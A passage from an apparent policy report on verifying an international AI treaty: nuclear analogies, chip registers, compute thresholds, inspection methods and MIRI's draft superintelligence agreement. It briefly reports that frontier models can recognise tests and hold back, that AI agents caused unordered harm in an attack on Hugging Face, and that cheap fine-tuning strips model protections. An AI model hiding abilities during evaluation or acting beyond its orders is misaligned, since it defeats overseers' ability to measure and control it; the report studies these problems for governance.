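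| Civilian value | Electricity and medicine | Most of manufacturing | Medicine, food and research | Almost every kind of office work, and research |
| Number of holders | Nine armed states; about 30 countries with power reactors | Thousands of plants | Very many laboratories | Perhaps a dozen frontier developers; a huge number of users |
| Visibility of a breach | Tests shake the ground; enrichment leaves particles | Victims show symptoms, but production can be hidden | An attack may look like a natural outbreak | A secret training run may look like ordinary computing |

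Frontier AI is most like nuclear technology before a model is finished, because only a few developers can train one and they need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could count. After training, AI is more like biology. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive, and no later inspection can establish that nobody kept a copy. A treaty based on counting would therefore have to work before developers release or lose control of the weights.

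A limit on computing power would also be less stable than a limit on nuclear material. The significant quantity for plutonium has stayed at 8 kg for about half a century because the physics has not changed, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. If the computing power needed for a particular dangerous ability halved every year, a limit that corresponds to 30,000 chips today would have to fall to about 940 chips after five years, and inspectors would have many more sites to watch.

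AI's civilian value also makes strict limits harder to accept. A country can give up enriching uranium and buy reactor fuel abroad, but few governments would give up advanced AI. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that the superpowers accepted nuclear limits more easily because more bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. By contrast, they see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being useful to a state.

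#### What OpenAI proposed

The best-known call for an AI version of the IAEA came from OpenAI, a frontier AI developer. *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. It proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a set level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely developers release a model and how they secure it.

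OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use, and starting with companies that volunteered before moving to national laws. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The authority would deal only with existential risk and leave other matters, such as what an AI model may say, to each country.

The real IAEA has few of these powers. It checks that states without nuclear weapons have not diverted nuclear material to make them. National regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors and decide whether they are safe to run, and the IAEA cannot order a plant to close. An authority that could restrict a model's release would be closer to the one Baruch proposed than to the IAEA, though OpenAI did not propose that it should own the developers. Governments that accept IAEA inspections have therefore not agreed to anything like what OpenAI proposed.

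#### The objections

Afina and Lewis objected a month later that nuclear materials are physical, scarce and traceable, while AI is software that developers increasingly design for mass use. They added that the world had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but had no hard scientific evidence that AI poses a catastrophic risk. They preferred national approval of products, modeled on the US Food and Drug Administration, and an international body like the UN's climate panel.

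Their point about evidence has weakened since 2023. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do serious harm that nobody ordered, although the attack was far from a catastrophe. The UN also now has the kind of scientific panel they wanted, and it has no power to inspect. Their point about software is right for models already in use but less convincing for training new ones, which they acknowledge can require heavy investment and supercomputers.

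Secrecy is a further obstacle. In October 2026, Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told the news site Lenta.ru that verifying a ban on AI would be "practically impossible". He cited the secrecy of the most advanced work, the number of users and how fast the technology spreads.

A more serious objection, from Rost, is that AI models are harder to measure than nuclear material. An inspector can weigh plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb, but testing what an AI model can do may require testers as capable as the model. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and some recent models can detect when they are being tested. Without a reliable way to measure what models can do, an agency organised like the IAEA would lack what makes the IAEA's findings credible.

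#### The replies

Supporters of the nuclear model answer that a treaty could limit things that inspectors can count, such as chips. Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms control, argued in 2023 that governments might reduce the difficulty of checking AI to a level they have managed before if they concentrate on hardware and develop the methods and institutions in advance. Whether inspectors could check chips and data centres is a technical question, but this reply partly answers Rost's objection, since an inspector does not have to outthink a model to count chips. Counting chips would not, however, show whether a model trained within the limit is safe.

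In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü ran the OPCW when it removed Syria's declared chemical weapons.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) examines 43 works that use nuclear history to recommend AI policy. The works fall into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety rules. The IAEA appears often, but most of the works that discuss it also stress its limits. Many recommend combining features of several institutions instead of copying one.

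Hatz concludes that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, helps people avoid approaches that have failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it is a much weaker claim than saying an IAEA for AI would work. The method also favours a positive answer, because Hatz left out works that did not engage closely with a nuclear case or did not recommend anything for AI. A writer who simply thought the comparison misleading was therefore less likely to be counted.

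### Lessons for an AI treaty

The lesson from Iraq applies almost unchanged to AI. A state could open every declared data centre to inspectors while training a model in an undeclared one. An AI treaty would need something like the Additional Protocol from the start, with declarations covering the supply of chips as well as their use, and short-notice visits to undeclared sites. These measures should be compulsory, since the states that most need checking are the most likely to decline a voluntary protocol.

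Governments would also have to use these powers. Challenge inspections lapsed because each one required a government to make an accusation. An AI agency could avoid this by routinely visiting some suspected sites every year, so that a visit did not imply guilt. The rules that let a host log off its computers would need rethinking, because inspectors would be coming to examine those computers.

The nuclear bargain, in which states accept inspections in exchange for technology, is harder to reproduce for AI. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz describes, would have participating states regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stay out. Other countries have a reason to join while a few states control the best chips, but they have less reason if they can download a model that is nearly as good for free.

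The NPT is also a poor guide to who should accept inspection. It leaves the five strongest nuclear powers largely uninspected, which in AI would mean exempting the United States and China. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better precedent, as is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, each kept inspectors outside a missile factory in the other's country. At the Soviet factory, Americans scanned canisters because part of a permitted missile looked like part of a banned one. Alan Hickey's study of that treaty, also in Hatz's review, concludes that an AI agreement will similarly need technical ways to tell permitted systems from restricted ones.

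The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows how to write rules for a dual-use technology. Its lists specify exactly what companies must declare, and its general ban covers chemicals that are not on the lists. An AI treaty could likewise combine a threshold for training compute with a general ban on building certain dangerous abilities, so that a developer could not evade the rules by training a dangerous model just below the threshold.

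North Korea's case shows that a treaty needs a way to respond when a state is caught cheating or withdraws. Baruch saw this in 1946, but the Soviet Union would not accept punishment without a veto, and neither the United States nor China is likely to accept such terms now. A more realistic treaty could require a departing state to return chips it had received under the agreement and keep its data centres open to inspectors for a year or more. The state might refuse, but other governments would then have a clear breach to respond to.

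Whichever country leads in AI can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan. Hatz reports that Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues found that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that they expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that locks in one country's advantage. They argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. An American offer to China would therefore have to limit American and Chinese developers at the same time.

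Wasil argues that an AI agreement might last 10, 30 or 50 years but not forever, because governments change and relations worsen. Wasil would use that time for joint research on how to build advanced AI safely. This approach suits AI better than nuclear weapons, because research might make AI safer but would not make a bomb less destructive.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the strongest argument against agreeing on a ban now and leaving inspections until later, because its members have had more than 50 years to add inspections and have not done so. Once a treaty is in force, a state that benefits from weak checks can block stronger ones without losing anything, whereas before that state joins, other governments can still refuse to sign a treaty that lacks them.

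## What AI inspectors could check

Most developers train their AI models on chips called GPUs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of inspectors under an AI treaty into three tasks: making sure that new chips go only to monitored data centres, finding existing chips that a state has hidden, and checking that nobody uses the monitored chips for forbidden work. The eight proposed AI agreements that the paper compares concentrate on watching known chips and pay less attention to controlling new ones or finding hidden ones.

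### From the factory to the data centre

Chip production is the easiest stage to watch because so few companies are involved. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three companies supply the fast memory that goes with them. An inspector could count the finished chips and compare the total with the memory and other parts used. Matching figures would be good evidence that nobody had made extra chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for frontier chips is infeasible today. These checks need no new technology, but no treaty gives anyone the right to carry them out.

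Sales and shipping records, unlike factory counts, show where chips go after they are made, although smugglers falsify these records. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, before the US Department of Justice broke it up. At about $30,000 a chip, that is more than 5,000 chips.

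A chip register would give each chip a number and record its owner and location until the chip is destroyed. Seven of the eight proposals include one. Inspectors could visit data centres and check the numbers against the register to confirm that no declared chip had gone missing, much as the IAEA does with its accounts of plutonium. An owner might still report a working chip as scrap and move it elsewhere.

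Chips sold before the register existed are a larger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

Inspectors could check a chip's location from a distance by sending it a coded question and timing the reply. Light travels 300 km in a thousandth of a second, so a reply that arrives within that time must come from less than 150 km away. Passing the message through a relay would only add delay, so it could not make a distant chip seem close. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could have another device answer for it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports an estimate that a network of several dozen servers could run these checks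 for less than $1 million over several years. The method needs engineering work but no basic research.

Remote video inspection of data centres is available sooner. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists it as "relatively established" and suggests using American export controls to test methods for later AI agreements. Inspectors could not tell a working chip from an empty case by video alone, so they would need to combine it with the timing check.

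### Buildings and electricity

Satellite images can reveal a data centre that a state has not declared, because its cooling equipment distinguishes it from other large buildings. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Epoch AI used satellite images, building permits and company documents to locate sites holding 15 percent of the world's frontier chips, although it looked only for large ones. An image can show that a data centre probably exists but can't show what its owner does there, and a state could hide one inside an ordinary factory.

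Inspectors could also check electricity use, since training a large model draws high, steady power for weeks and power companies already meter it. However, climate simulations and other scientific computing can have a similar pattern of power use. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm. A government that controls the power company could also alter the readings.

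### Records of training runs

Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, already record which chips each customer uses and for how long, but these billing records don't show what the computing is for. Software can often infer this from patterns of power and network use. In research that Ansari cites, such software recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

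A customer could also split a run between several cloud companies. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations to train. Its developers could in theory have divided that into 58 runs of 10²² operations each. Regulators would notice only if the companies shared their records. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls audits of the capacity that cloud companies provide to customers "novel".

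A developer could instead prove how it trained a particular model. It would save copies of the weights at intervals during training and record which data it used between them. An inspector would choose an interval, repeat that part of the training and see whether the result matched the next saved copy. A match would show that the recorded steps produced the model, but not that the developer had declared all its other training runs. This method, called proof of training, does not yet work at the scale of a frontier model.

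Meters inside the chips would help reveal undeclared runs. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and someone who controls the chip's internal software can access them. A more secure design, which no one has yet manufactured, would scatter 10,000 small circuits across the chip. Each would disable its part of the chip when an approved allowance of computing ran out. Together, the circuits would use about 0.5 percent of the chip's transistors.

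### Reports from staff

Employees may know about things that inspectors cannot learn from chips and buildings, such as false entries in the register or a plan to keep training past an agreed limit. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would protect whistleblowers, and four include interviews or other human sources. Human sources revealed Iran's secret nuclear sites and the size of the Soviet biological programme.

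Inspectors can use a tip to decide where to look, but it is weak evidence on its own, because an employee may be mistaken or a rival government may have planted the story. California already protects whistleblowers at frontier developers, while someone in a secret military project could go to prison for contacting inspectors. Small sites are also harder to expose through tips because fewer people work there.

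### How ready the methods are

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor AI hardware, control it, or check claims about how it is used. The table gives examples from each category. Some methods fall into more than one category because a simple version exists but a stronger one does not.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Physical inspections, power monitoring, cloud billing records, export controls |
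| Near-term | It needs engineering but no basic research | Chip register, location checks by timing, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Requires research and development | It is plausible, but no working prototype exists | Secure meters in chips, proof of training, off-switches in chips |
| Speculative | Nobody has a clear plan for building it | Locks that need several governments' approval before a training run |

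Ansari, who works in computing at the University of Chester, reviewed policy and engineering research from 2022 to 2026 and adapted a scale that engineers use to rate how ready new technology is. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. The ratings are still one person's reading of published work. No panel of experts reviewed them, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret.

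Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty needs most are the least mature. This is true of secure meters and proof of training, but governments could already start physical inspection, which is also on Ansari's list of core treaty methods. Even so, this may overstate how ready inspection is. An ordinary visit to a data centre is easy to arrange, but earlier research cited by Ansari found that the most demanding audits, with short-notice visits and tests designed to expose deliberate deception, were not yet feasible.

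Secure meters could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If work began in 2026, they would be in general use between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may spread to more countries, and training to more sites, until governments can no longer get the meters into most of the chips that matter. This would happen by 2032 on a pessimistic view and not until about 2036 on an optimistic one.

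The meters would also sit in data centres controlled by the state under inspection. Ansari argues that they don't need to withstand every attack. A national laboratory could open and alter a few chips but probably not thousands, and inspectors could look for the damage, as they look for broken seals at nuclear plants. A more serious danger is that a government could hide a flaw in the design or manufacture of a whole production run.

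### Why a fixed compute limit loses its force

Suppose a treaty requires inspection of every training run above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 10¹⁵ operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days, so a 10²⁶-operation run would need about 29,000 chips to finish in that time. They would use roughly 29 megawatts, so satellites should find them.

If better training methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model would need about 9,600 chips after one year and 3,200 after two. Within a year, the site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. The network that Gomes describes smuggled enough chips for the run in the second year.

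The assumption of a threefold gain is close to the best-known estimate. In 2024, a team including researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every 8 months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every 8 months is a 2.8-fold reduction each year. In January 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly factor was about 4. These figures describe average progress before 2026, and the rate could be higher now if AI models are speeding up research on training methods.

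| Yearly efficiency gain | Chips needed today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 29,000 | 16,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 times | 29,000 | 9,600 | 3,200 |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 29,000 | 5,500 | 1,000 |

Even at the slowest rate in the table, the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips within two years. Without better methods, a cheat could still complete today's run with 9,000 chips by taking about 320 days instead of 100.

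If training efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A developer could then build it without crossing the treaty's limit. Governments could lower the limit to match, but that would bring in many more developers. Raising it would leave fewer developers covered. Ansari notes a proposal to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations because the computing used for the largest models has doubled about every six months. The limit therefore has to rise over time if it is meant to cover only the leading developers, but fall if it is meant to cover a particular dangerous ability.

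The Institute for Law & AI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* calls this kind of failure "governance misspecification", in which a rule uses a stand-in for the thing it is meant to control and the stand-in stops working. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that relies on tracking chips, and acknowledges that new development methods could weaken it. Governments might also restrict the research that produces efficiency gains. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how they could check compliance, but a few researchers testing an idea on a small number of chips would be much harder to find than a large training run.

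Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about chips that inspectors already know of. A lower limit does not make each one harder to monitor, and inspectors who suspect a violation could have the whole site switched off. If the register also included every new chip, inspectors would need to search for hidden ones only when a state joined the treaty. These conclusions cover specialised AI chips, not the graphics cards in home computers, and do not address whether governments would consent. They are a reason to begin registering chips early, since inspectors may later have to find any chip sold before registration begins.

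### Chips and capability

Inspectors could count every chip perfectly and still not know what a model can do. Developers can add abilities after the main training run through fine-tuning, which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computing. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's protections, and the job can be too small for a chip register to detect. Gomes cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples weakened a commercial model's protections for less than $0.20.

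Computing power also matters when people use a model. A model may solve a harder problem if it can reason for longer or make many attempts and choose the best one. A developer could therefore keep a training run below the limit and make up for some of the lost capability by using a lot of computing power when the model runs. Ansari found almost no proposals for inspecting this use, which runs on the same chips as ordinary customers' requests.

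Copied weights break the link altogether, because someone who downloads a small model may need only one computer to run it. Gomes notes that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs let people run many of them at home.

Developers can also train one model in several places. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. In one run, the computers exchanged updates only every 38 minutes, which left little network traffic for an inspector to notice. If a developer spread 29,000 chips over four sites, each site would use less than 10 megawatts. Frontier models are much larger than those trained this way so far, and it is unclear whether the method would work at that size. A chip register would still help, because splitting a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it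 needs.

### Testing the model itself

Inspectors could test what a model does instead of relying on chips as a stand-in. For example, they could ask it to break into a practice computer network or plan the production of a dangerous virus. Failure would not prove that the model lacks the ability, since the testers may have used poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised tests with up to 80 percent accuracy, and argues that giving inspectors the weights and training records would not solve the problem.

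Rost argues that testers must be as capable as what they test. By that standard, inspectors would have to know as much as the developer's engineers, and perhaps as much as the model.

The second demand is too strong for many tests, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. A tester who could not break into a network can still see from the network's records that the model did. The demand is more convincing for tests with no clear result, such as whether a plan for a new pathogen would work, because the tester cannot safely try the plan.

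The need for expertise equal to the developer's is harder to avoid, because someone has to know which abilities to look for and how to bring them out, and the developer's engineers have usually worked with the model for months. Developers are also recruiting weapons experts. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) cites an Anthropic job advertisement that required at least five years' experience in chemical weapons or explosives defence. The OPCW has similar expertise but cannot compel a company to submit its test results for outside review.

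Britain's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to test frontier models. But Rost notes that the institute depends on developers' cooperation and cannot block a release. A treaty could reduce developers' advantage over inspectors by requiring developers to hand over their test results and help inspectors get the best performance from the model. Inspectors could then repeat a sample of the tests and add some of their own. These checks would be better at catching false reports than at finding an ability that nobody had thought to test.

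### Inspection and secrecy

Giving inspectors more access increases the risks to developers and governments. An inspector with full access to a data centre could steal model weights, learn valuable training methods or read customers' private messages. A state might also suspect a rival's inspectors of spying on military work. Several researchers therefore want inspectors to be able to verify a claim without seeing the information behind it.

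Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a way to do this by recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre:

1. A device on each outside network connection copies the traffic.
2. It turns each piece of data into a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal what the data says.
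3. The inspector receives only the hashes, while the operator stores the original data.
4. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the operator must send the matching data to a secure computing centre.
5. That centre repeats the declared work and tells the inspector whether the results match, without revealing the data.

Random checks can detect false records even if the inspector examines only a tiny share of the traffic. Suppose one record in a thousand is false. The chance that 3,200 random checks find at least one false record is 1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰, or about 96 percent, however many records there are. If only one record in 100,000 were false, the same number of checks would find one only about 3 percent of the time.

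Both sides also have to trust the equipment. The American and Chinese governments, for example, would each suspect a hidden flaw in a processor the other had supplied. In this design, glass splitters send the same light signal to both sides, so the operator can confirm that the inspector receives only hashes. The device also rewrites parts of each network message and changes its timing, since an operator could use either to send information out secretly.

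Cankaya and colleagues have designed this device but not built it. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The design assumes that guards or cameras prevent anyone from adding a secret connection, and it cannot find an undeclared data centre. Inside a declared one, it is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of forbidden training out through the network, but it does not directly stop the training. Repeating the declared work exactly is also difficult, because the same model can give slightly different results each time it runs.

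Privacy-preserving checks address concerns about trade secrets better than concerns about sovereignty. A government might agree to share hashes from its data centres but refuse chips that a foreign authority could switch off. Ansari thinks states that import chips will resist any arrangement that leaves the power to switch them off with the few countries that make them.

### Auditing how developers work

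Governments could also write rules about how developers work instead of how capable their models are, as Martin and Kelly suggest in their second article. For example, a treaty could require a developer to pause at agreed points in a training run, carry out certain tests, and get an independent person's approval before continuing. An auditor would not need to match the model's abilities to check whether the developer had taken these steps.

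Such rules would also weaken less as training became more efficient, if they covered all of a named developer's work and not only runs above a fixed size. They would still miss a developer that followed the rules in one data centre and trained a second model in another. A developer could also complete every required step and still release a dangerous model, so Martin and Kelly's approach depends on how good the required tests are. Privacy-preserving records could at least let American and Chinese auditors confirm that developers in the other country had run their tests before training continued, without any developer handing over its model.

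## The powers, votes and sanctions of an international AI agency

Checks on chips, models and developers' records matter only if someone has the right to carry them out and governments act on the results. An international AI agency would be an intergovernmental body that sets rules for frontier AI, checks compliance or enforces the rules. Proposals differ mainly in how much one body should do and which governments should control it.

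### What the agency would do

Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed the proposals in 2023 and sorted them into seven models, according to the institution's main job:

- building scientific agreement about AI
- building political agreement and setting norms
- coordinating national policies
- enforcing standards or restrictions
- responding to emergencies
- running joint research
- distributing benefits and access

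Only a body that enforces standards or restrictions would need inspectors and penalties.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) groups related functions into four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would report on the science, much as the UN's scientific panel now does. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and possibly monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced models, and an AI Safety Project would give researchers models and computing power for safety work.

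The team, which included staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, doubted that the governance organisation could keep its standards up to date or persuade enough states to join. They thought monitoring across major geopolitical divides would be very difficult, although rival powers might share an interest in safety.

An agency that both promoted AI and inspected it would attract member states more easily, because they would get something in return for letting inspectors in, as they do from the IAEA. But an agency that promotes a technology has a reason to play down its dangers. Governments could avoid this conflict by creating two bodies with the same members. One would give a country access to advanced models only while that country accepted inspections from the other.

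The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, favours a system centred on the UN in its 2025 report *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*. It recommends learning from the IAEA's mix of inspection and technical help, and from the binding dispute settlement of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO is a less encouraging example than the report suggests, because the United States blocked appointments to its appeals body until, in December 2019, too few judges remained to hear cases.

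Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued in 2024 that a single institution could not cover a technology with so many uses. They expected a "regime complex", a network of partly overlapping bodies. Governments could build it from whatever they already agree on. It suits advice and standards better than enforcement, because enforcement tasks such as finding a hidden data centre need one responsible body.

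### Certifying countries instead of companies

In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an agency that would set minimum standards for national regulation of civilian AI, audit each country's laws and regulator, and certify the countries that met the standards. It would not inspect developers. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries AI chips.

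Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes safety standards that national regulators apply to airlines and manufacturers. It audits the regulators but cannot ground an aircraft, and other countries impose the penalties. In May 2021, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found that Mexico's regulator did not meet ICAO standards, and Mexican airlines could not add flights to the United States until September 2023.

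An agency like this could be small, and developers would show their secrets only to their own government. But a certified regulator may still be too close to the companies it regulates. The FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on the FAA's judgement. After two crashes that killed 346 people, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. An AI agency would therefore need to test a sample of models itself, at least in the few countries that have frontier developers.

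Penalties would also work better against Mexico than against the United States. If an agency refused to certify American regulation, its members would have to stop buying American AI products, which many of their companies depend on.

Haydn Belfield's 2025 proposal relies more on controlling chips. Its four institutions are national regulation of frontier AI, an international agency that monitors this regulation, a "Secure Chips Agreement", and a joint project led by the United States to develop frontier AI. Under the chips agreement, a country without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. This restriction is easier to enforce than a ban on products that rely on AI, which might eventually cover almost all products. But it would give the countries that control chip supplies great influence over which countries count as well regulated.

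### The draft superintelligence agreement

The most detailed design for a powerful agency is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025. It would ban anyone from building superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades. MIRI concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

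The draft limits the computing power that developers may use for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Advance report, including code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned, unless the agency grants an exception |
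| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The main ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model with that much computation. People could keep using existing models, and the agency could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. MIRI set the limit low because nobody knows how much training is dangerous and because training methods keep improving.

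#### Chips and research

Governments would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. The chips would still belong to their owners, who could use them remotely. Each government would update its register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before anyone moved chips. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

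MIRI calculates that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a group of chips too small to declare would be impractical. MIRI accepts that inspectors may struggle to find groups above the declaration limit but with fewer than 100 chips.

The draft also restricts research on better general-purpose training methods, ways to spread training across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. The agency would decide which work to supervise and which to prohibit. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research, but they could continue work on specific uses, such as drug discovery, that did not make AI more generally capable. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading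 AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, so tracking many of them may be feasible.

These research controls are the draft's most intrusive part, but the training limit would soon become ineffective without them. If the computing power needed to train a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fall below the limit in just over four years. In the United States, the ban on publishing research would be hard to defend under the First Amendment. MIRI admits that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing, although it thinks an unregulated race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule.

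### Membership and votes

An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would control the agency. The Council could act only if both countries agreed. A technical body under a director-general would coordinate monitoring and propose changes to the limits, and either country could veto a proposed change. In an emergency, the director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

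This design favours speed over equality. Two governments can usually decide faster than 190, and neither is likely to join a body in which others could outvote it on national security. The two could also start before other countries join, but they would still need to bring those countries in, because MIRI expects that developers elsewhere could reach the frontier within a couple of years.

Other members would have to accept rules they could not vote on. They could suggest amendments and attend discussions by invitation, but the Council could amend the treaty without their consent. If a French company wanted to train a model with 10²³ operations, an American inspector and a Chinese inspector would each have to approve the training. The technical body would also have to pass everything it learned about French developers to the American and Chinese governments, whose own companies compete with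 them.

Taiwan is a separate problem because it makes most of the world's advanced AI chips but is not a UN member. MIRI suggests copying the arrangement for Taiwan's nuclear facilities, which the IAEA inspects under an agreement that also involves the United States. China would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for chip factories.

### Staff and money

Under the draft agreement, Council members would pay for the agency, so the United States or China could weaken it by withholding money. A small levy on chips would make it more independent. A levy of 0.1 percent on a $30,000 chip would raise $30, or $150 million for every five million chips sold.

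The agency would also struggle to match the salaries that frontier developers pay. MIRI proposes relying heavily on American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services, which would bring expertise but would not be neutral. The Astralis Foundation's call for grant proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, suggests that middle powers could act as neutral parties in verification. Middle powers are countries such as Canada, Japan and Brazil, which have some international influence but much less than the United States or China. Their AI safety institutes could lend engineers to the agency, but many of these countries are American allies, so China might object to their staff.

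### If a member hides a cluster

Suppose a member outside the Council hides 20,000 H100s in a factory, and Japanese intelligence finds them. The draft provides for five steps:

1. Japan notifies the suspected state, the director-general and the Council. The state must acknowledge this within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy Japan, it asks for a challenge inspection, which the United States and China must both approve.
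3. The state must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials may watch it and search people and vehicles as they leave.
4. Inspectors whom both Japan and the suspected state have accepted examine the site.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it can require the state to give up the chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action.

Inspectors could arrive on about the sixth day if the Council decided at once. At 40 percent of their peak speed, the hidden chips could reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations in 35 hours, before the state's first reply was due. Training a new frontier model would take much longer, about 145 days for 10²⁶ operations. A more urgent danger is that the state might already have the weights of a powerful model and train it further. The limit for further training is 10²³ operations, which the chips would reach in three and a half hours.

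This procedure could work against a state without powerful allies, but China could veto an inspection of a state it wanted to protect. MIRI says it modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that convention requires a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection.

#### If the cheat is a great power

If China hid the cluster and American intelligence found it, China could veto the inspection, a finding that it had broken the treaty, and any penalty from the Council, because the draft does not exclude an accused country from voting. The United States could do the same if China caught it cheating.

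The draft's remaining remedy is "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. A member could take them without the Council's permission if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence. Members should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the Council would review the action. Members would also promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed government is unlikely to keep that promise while another country bombs its territory.

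The legal basis for these strikes is also weak. MIRI relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article concerns armed attacks, and training a model is not one. Under Article 103, the Charter overrides any conflicting treaty. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of countries that never joined, yet the draft would allow strikes against them too.

Fear of a strike might still deter the United States or China from cheating, but that deterrence would come from each other's armed forces, which exist without a treaty. The agency could add reliable evidence, but only if the accused country could not block the inspection.

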